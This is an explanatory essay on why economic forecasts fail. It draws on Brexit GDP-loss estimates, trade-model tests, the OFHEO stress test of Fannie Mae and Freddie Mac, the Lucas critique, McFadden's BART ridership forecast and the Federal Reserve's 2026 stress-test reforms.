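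One of the five is a synthetic control, in which a computer finds the weighted mix of countries that best matches Britain over the ten years before the vote. The economists keep those weights fixed and treat any later gap as the effect of Brexit. The best match was 61% United States, 11% Estonia, 10% Greece and 7% Italy, with small shares of four other countries. By early 2025, the gap ranged from 6% to 10% across the five methods and averaged 8%. When the economists repeated the analysis as if each of the other countries had suffered the shock instead, Britain was still at the bottom of the range for GDP and investment.

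The second method compares British firms with each other. Bloom and colleagues used survey answers and company accounts for about 7,000 firms to construct an index of each firm's exposure to the EU before the vote. It is the average of six measures:

- exports to the EU as a share of sales
- imports from the EU as a share of costs
- the share of workers from other EU countries
- the share of sales subject to EU regulation
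- the share of directors from other EU countries
- whether an EU company owned the firm

They then estimated the equation

growth = β × exposure × after + firm effect + year effect + error

"After" is 1 for the years after the vote and 0 for the years before. The firm effect allows for firms that always grow faster than others, and the year effect allows for events that affect every firm equally. β therefore measures how much more growth slowed at exposed firms than at unexposed ones. The economists added each firm's own estimate of the damage from COVID-19, which barely changed the results.

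From 2017 to 2023, investment at a firm with an exposure of 0.1, about the average, grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than at a firm with none. Over seven years, this adds up to about 12%. For employment and productivity, the yearly effect was about half a point. Combining these losses gives a fall in GDP of about 6% by the 2023–24 financial year.

This calculation assumes that Brexit had no effect on firms without direct links to the EU. If those firms lost customers because others were cutting back, 6% is too low. It could also be too high, because the most exposed firms had been growing faster than the rest before 2016, and some of them might have slowed down anyway. The study also found no significant effect of exposure on sales growth, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of output, although higher prices may have hidden a fall in the quantities sold.

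In a 2026 revision, Bloom and colleagues extend the data to the end of 2025. They still estimate a GDP loss of 6% to 8%, but their estimate of the investment loss is now 12% to 13% instead of 12% to 18%. The 18% came from comparing countries, so the two methods now agree much better on investment. They are also slightly more cautious about the 2016 forecasts, which they first called accurate over five years and now call "relatively accurate in the short to medium term".

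### Five years of waiting

Bloom and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were too small partly because nobody expected the exit to take so long. Parliament rejected the first withdrawal agreement in 2019. Britain formally left on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the EU's single market until the end of that year, and talks over Northern Ireland continued into 2023.

After the vote, just under 40% of firms named Brexit as one of their three main sources of uncertainty, and around 55% did so in early 2019. Nearly 10% of finance chiefs spent at least six hours a week preparing for Brexit. Most of the 2016 forecasts did not include the cost of this uncertainty.

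This was an error in the scenario, but the models were also partly at fault. Other research found that Britain's goods trade with the EU fell only after the new rules took effect in January 2021. By then, according to Bloom and colleagues, much of the loss of productivity had already happened. The average forecast was therefore close to the actual 2021 loss, but most of that loss came from costs the forecast had left out, and the trade barriers it relied on had hardly begun to have an effect. Nobody has shown what the same models would have predicted with the true timetable and an allowance for uncertainty, which would be the proper test.

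### Critics of the measurement

In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, the economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit did some harm but considers an 8% loss of GDP implausible. The British economy grew by about 12% after 2016. With another 8%, it would have grown faster than any other G7 economy except the United States, which Jessop treats as an exception because it had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. Britain's GDP per person grew slightly less than France's and slightly more than Germany's.

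The criticism is strong against the synthetic control, which gives the United States a weight of 61%, so every five points of American growth unrelated to Brexit add about three points to the estimated British loss. It is weaker against the overall result, because weighting countries by size and closeness to Britain, which favors its large European neighbors, still gave a loss of 6%. France and Germany are also imperfect benchmarks, since Brexit probably hurt them a little and Germany lost output when Russian gas stopped.

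Minford and Zhu (2023) also distrust comparisons with other countries. They used a statistical model of the British economy alone to look for changes around the dates of the referendum and the exit from the single market. They found only temporary effects, with slightly lower GDP and trade and slightly higher inflation. Their method avoids having to choose comparison countries, but it is better at finding a sudden disruption than the kind of loss Bloom and colleagues report, which builds up by less than 1% a year.

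The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, kept its estimate at 4%, according to Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025). The office assumes that British trade will be 15% lower in the long run than it would have been inside the EU. Jessop thinks the true figure is at most a few percent, because strong exports of services have largely made up for weak trade in goods. If so, Brexit has reduced trade, the main channel in the forecasts, by less than forecasters assumed, even if the total loss has been larger.

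The firm-level estimate is the best evidence for a substantial loss because it does not depend on American growth. Its weaknesses differ from those of the country comparison, and both give similar timing for the loss. The case for a loss of around 6% is therefore stronger than the case for 8%, and anyone who argues for a loss near zero has to explain why exposed firms cut investment and hiring.

### When tariffs go up

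Brexit raised trade barriers between rich economies, which is rare. Bloom and colleagues see a parallel in the 2025 US tariffs, because the announcements left firms unsure what the final trading arrangements would be. A forecast that only replaces old tariff rates with new ones would leave out such uncertainty, as most Brexit forecasts did.

Many governments still use models like those used for NAFTA to make such forecasts. One of the most common comes from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a network of researchers that also maintains a database of 140 countries and regions and 57 industries. Kehoe and colleagues tested the standard version on four trade agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008. They calibrated it to 2004 data, set the tariffs between each agreement's two partners to zero and compared the predicted growth of each industry's exports with the actual growth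 from 2002 to 2015. They started from 2002 because trade often changes as soon as governments announce an agreement.

| Exporter and importer | Correlation for GTAP | Correlation for the little-traded products rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
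| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The test is more convincing than the one on NAFTA, because Kehoe had first noticed the importance of little-traded goods in NAFTA data. Kehoe and colleagues still made some decisions after the event. They left out US petroleum exports to Chile, which rose from 2% to 34% of the total because of fracking, and Australian beef exports to the United States, which remained under a quota while mad cow disease pushed up prices. Both exclusions are reasonable, and they show that tariffs may account for little of an industry's trade growth over 13 years.

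All of these tests are of tariff cuts. The effects of a tariff increase may be easier to predict in one respect, because the goods that will lose sales are already in the base-year data. But if the United States taxes imports from one country more than those from others, buyers will look for new suppliers. Some of those suppliers will have sold almost nothing to Americans before, and a model calibrated to old trade shares will again underestimate their share of the new trade.

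## When relationships estimated before an event stop holding

Most of the numbers in a trade model come from a single base year. Other predictions rely on coefficients that statisticians fit to many years of data, such as a coefficient for how much mortgage defaults rise when house prices fall. These predictions can fail even if the coefficients fit the past very well, because people may stop behaving as they did in the data.

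The US government learned this from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee mortgages made by other lenders. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. From 2002, a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a stress test every quarter to predict whether they could survive ten years of bad conditions. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, wrote in a paper series published by Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

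Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the most important part of the test to find out why it had failed.

### How the test worked

The test started with the mortgages the companies already had. For each group of loans, it used their age, their original size relative to the value of the house, whether the owners lived there, and whether they had passed up earlier chances to refinance. OFHEO then added assumed paths for interest rates and house prices. It took the house price path from Texas and three neighboring states between 1984 and 1993, a period that included a regional slump. The model used this path to calculate the probability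 that a borrower would owe more than the house was worth.

A formula called a multinomial logit turned this information into a probability of default:

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

D is a score for defaulting and R is a score for repaying early, each the sum of coefficients for the loan's characteristics. The 1 stands for borrowers who keep paying. A loan for more than 90% of the house's value added 0.233 to D, while a loan for 60% or less subtracted 1.150. The difference is 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4, so borrowers with small down payments were roughly four times as likely to default as otherwise similar borrowers with large ones.

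The last step calculated how much the defaults would cost. For example, a hypothetical company that guarantees 500 loans of $200,000 each for a fee of 0.2% a year earns $200,000 a year. If it loses $60,000 on each default, the fees cover three defaults a year, and any further defaults reduce its capital. The law required each company to have enough capital to last the full ten years, plus 30% for other risks.

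OFHEO estimated the coefficients in its stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still showed that both companies had far more capital than they needed.

### An outdated model and a mild scenario

Frame and colleagues studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. To test the default model separately from the scenario, they gave it the house prices and interest rates that later occurred. The model still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans held at the end of 2007 would default within two years, but about 2% did. For 2008, the figures were 0.5% and 2.5%.

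Re-estimating the same model every quarter using the latest seven years of data roughly halved its errors after 2006. By the end of 2008, the new coefficients implied that borrowers with small down payments were 16 times as likely to default as those with large ones, compared with four times under the original coefficients. The forecasts improved further when the model also included local unemployment, county house prices, credit scores and whether lenders had documented borrowers' incomes. The first two accounted for most of that improvement.

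They lacked the data to update the adjustments OFHEO had made to match the default rates of some especially bad loans from the 1980s, so their version of OFHEO's model leaves those adjustments out. They don't think the omission matters much.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed house prices would fall by 11% from peak to trough, but they fell by almost 18%. It assumed prices would first rise by 2% over two and a half years, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. Frame and colleagues think it is fairer to criticize the early rise than the size of the fall. House price indices had never recorded such a large national decline, and the cost of protecting the companies against every imaginable disaster could exceed the benefit.

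The table shows when the test would first have required more capital for these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45% of their value.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original coefficients | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
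| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the end of 2006 |

Either updating the coefficients or using the actual house prices would have produced the warning three quarters earlier. Doing both and adding the extra variables would have given almost two years' notice.

Even with OFHEO's own house prices, the predicted loss depended heavily on the model. In the third quarter of 2008, it was 0.51% of the loans' value with the original model, 1.7% with the re-estimated one, and about 3.7% with the one that had extra variables. On roughly $3.9 trillion of loans, these losses range from $20 billion to $144 billion. The companies lost $181 billion on their guarantees of single-family mortgages from 2008 to 2010. The comparison is rough because the guarantees also covered other types of loan and the test discounted future losses.

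Even the best version implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and blame the rule limiting the test to existing loans. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

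### Why OFHEO kept the old coefficients

The law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so the agency printed every equation and coefficient. Any important change would have needed another round of public comment. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

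The companies could also see from the published formula which risks would not increase their required capital. For example, the model did not account for whether a lender had checked the borrower's income. Frame and colleagues say this would have let the companies take on such risks, but their results give little evidence that it caused the failure. Adding credit scores and income documentation barely improved the forecasts, and the companies' lending standards had loosened only modestly in their data.

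### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to using fitted coefficients to predict the effects of a new policy. People consider the rules when they decide what to do, so a coefficient estimated under the old rules may change when the rules do.

His best-known target was the idea that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. For years, everyone expects inflation of 2%. A statistician studying those years finds that

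unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

and advises the government that inflation of 6% will reduce unemployment to 4%. It does so at first. But once people expect 6% inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6%. The relationship is now

unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation

and the government has more inflation with no fewer people out of work.

The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often coefficients change enough to matter. *The Lucas critique in practice* reviews the articles in a large citation index that cite Lucas's paper and finds virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. It also gives a counterexample from British data, where an estimated relationship for the demand for money passed a test designed to detect such changes. Many of the articles may have cited Lucas without testing the claim, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove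 that coefficients are usually stable. Still, with so little evidence for the critique, a critic should explain who would change their behavior and why.

### When an average shifts

In the inflation example, the forecast failed because the constant rose from 7 to 9, which raised average unemployment at any given rate of inflation, while the slope stayed at −0.5. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry call such a change a location shift and describe unexpected location shifts as "the key culprit" in forecast failure.

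A simple model shows why:

growth = m + b × (export growth − its average)

Suppose average growth, m, is 2.5%, exports grow by 4% in an average year, and each extra point of export growth adds b = 0.5 points to growth. The model forecasts growth of 1.5% when exports grow by 2%, and 3.5% when they grow by 6%. If b rises to 0.8, actual growth is 0.9% in the bad year and 4.1% in the good one. Each forecast misses by 0.6 points, but in opposite directions, so they are right on average. If b stays at 0.5 but m falls to 1%, growth is 0% and 2%, and both forecasts are 1.5 points too high. Forecasts will stay too high until somebody lowers m in the model, even if the model described the past perfectly.

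When a coefficient is wrong, the resulting errors average out only while the explanatory variable stays near its usual level. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the average loan rose from 55% of the house's current value in 2006 to more than 75% in 2009, so predictions based on coefficients that understated the danger of high debt consistently underestimated risk.

In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) used British data to test a simple remedy, adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the last forecast was two points too high, the forecaster lowers the next one by two points. For annual GDP growth from 2008 to early 2011, this reduced the typical error of a model based on past growth from 1.65 to 0.98 percentage points. The remedy can't help with the first forecast after a shift, because no error from after the shift is available yet.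 It can also make forecasts worse when the average hasn't changed. In one model of UK unemployment from 2009 to 2014, it raised the typical error from 1.08 to 1.37 points.

The unemployment forecasts also show that one relationship can fail while a related one holds. In the early 1990s British GDP fell by 2% and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In 2008–09 GDP fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. A model that predicted unemployment from GDP growth therefore greatly overestimated the rise. Castle and colleagues got much better forecasts from the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate, using a relationship established before the recession from data going back to the 19th century. It held because interest rates fell sharply along with output.

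### Predicting the riders of a railway that did not exist

Some coefficients do carry over to a new situation. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden wanted to predict how many people would commute on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway under construction around San Francisco. BART had no past ridership to extrapolate, but commuters' existing choices between cars and buses showed how much they disliked waiting, walking and paying.

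McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and fitted a multinomial logit, the same type of formula that OFHEO later used for mortgages. An invented example shows how it can handle a new form of transport. Suppose the data give each option a score of

V = −0.04 × minutes − 0.5 × dollars

and its share of commuters is e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the options. A car takes 30 minutes and costs $2, so V is −2.2. A bus takes 60 minutes and costs $1, so V is −2.9. The car gets 67% of commuters and the bus 33%. A new train that takes 45 minutes and costs $2 has a V of −2.8. The formula predicts that it will attract 27%, leaving 49% for cars and 24% for buses. It needs only the train's time and price, provided that people care about minutes and dollars as much as before.

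The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, compares his own forecast with what the team found when it interviewed the same people again in 1975:

| Trips to work | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
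| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck. The average error across the four options was about two percentage points, and McFadden says that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". His team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. The formula may have contributed to the bus error. It assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of riders from every existing one, whereas a train probably attracts a larger proportion of bus passengers than of drivers.

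The forecast would have been much closer than the official 15% even if it had been off by four points, as the one for driving alone was. Good forecasts for new railways were also rare. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study of ten federally funded US rail projects, whose ridership forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

### Checking an old input

The mortgage and railway forecasts used the same type of formula, so the formula cannot explain why one failed and the other largely succeeded. The data and the events differed, and a forecaster can check for most of these differences in advance.

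Forecasters can check whether the new event lies within the range of the data. BART's travel times and fares were not far from those of cars and buses. OFHEO's data included regional housing slumps but no national one as deep as the fall after 2006. Variables also need to be checked in combination, because high debt and falling prices may each be in the data without ever having occurred together across a whole country. At the extreme, the data contain almost nothing from which to estimate a response, as with goods that Mexico hardly imported before NAFTA.

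The forecaster should also ask whether people would behave as before. The opening of a railway gave San Francisco's commuters no reason to value their time differently. Patients in 2020, however, had reason to avoid hospitals, which is why the old flu study predicted the wrong direction of change in health-care demand. Companies that know the regulator's formula have a reason to look for risks it leaves out.

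An input that nobody has re-estimated for years is especially suspect. A forecaster without new data can still divide the old data into earlier and later periods and estimate the coefficient in each. If it changed a lot between them, it may well change again. Regular updating helps less when the change is sudden. The re-estimated mortgage model predicted a sharp rise in defaults, but only after its data included some of the new defaults.

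The remaining check is to change an input by a plausible amount and see how much the prediction moves. The prediction for Germany without Russian gas did badly on this check, because halving the elasticity made the predicted loss almost five times as large. Standard errors are a poor guide to what is plausible, because they usually assume that the relationship stays the same. Differences between periods or countries are a better guide. Changing several inputs together is also useful. In the mortgage test, using either new coefficients or harsher house prices gave a warning only in late 2007, but using both gave one much earlier.

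### How the Federal Reserve updates its tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run stress tests on large banks since 2009 and uses the results to set how much capital they must hold. It is now moving toward the kind of openness that made OFHEO's model hard to change. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models' equations, variables and coefficients and invite comments on them (Federal Reserve, 2025). Its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test would mostly reuse the 2025 models while the Fed reviewed those comments. The Fed also left the banks' test-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

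The Fed's board approved the new system by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models, so unlike OFHEO, it will have a regular occasion to update them. It can make minor model changes without a consultation, though banking associations had asked it to propose every model change for public comment in a letter published by Mondo Visione in February 2026.

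From 2028 the Fed will also set each bank's capital requirement from the average of its last two yearly stress test results. Bao Yilong reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in required capital. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

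Averaging helps if a jump in predicted losses comes from noise in the model, but it delays the response to a real increase. If a bank's predicted loss rises from 2% to 6% of its assets and stays there, the two-year average is 4% in the first year and reaches 6% only in the second. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed less than a year after the re-estimated mortgage model would first have required more capital than the legal minimum under OFHEO's scenario.
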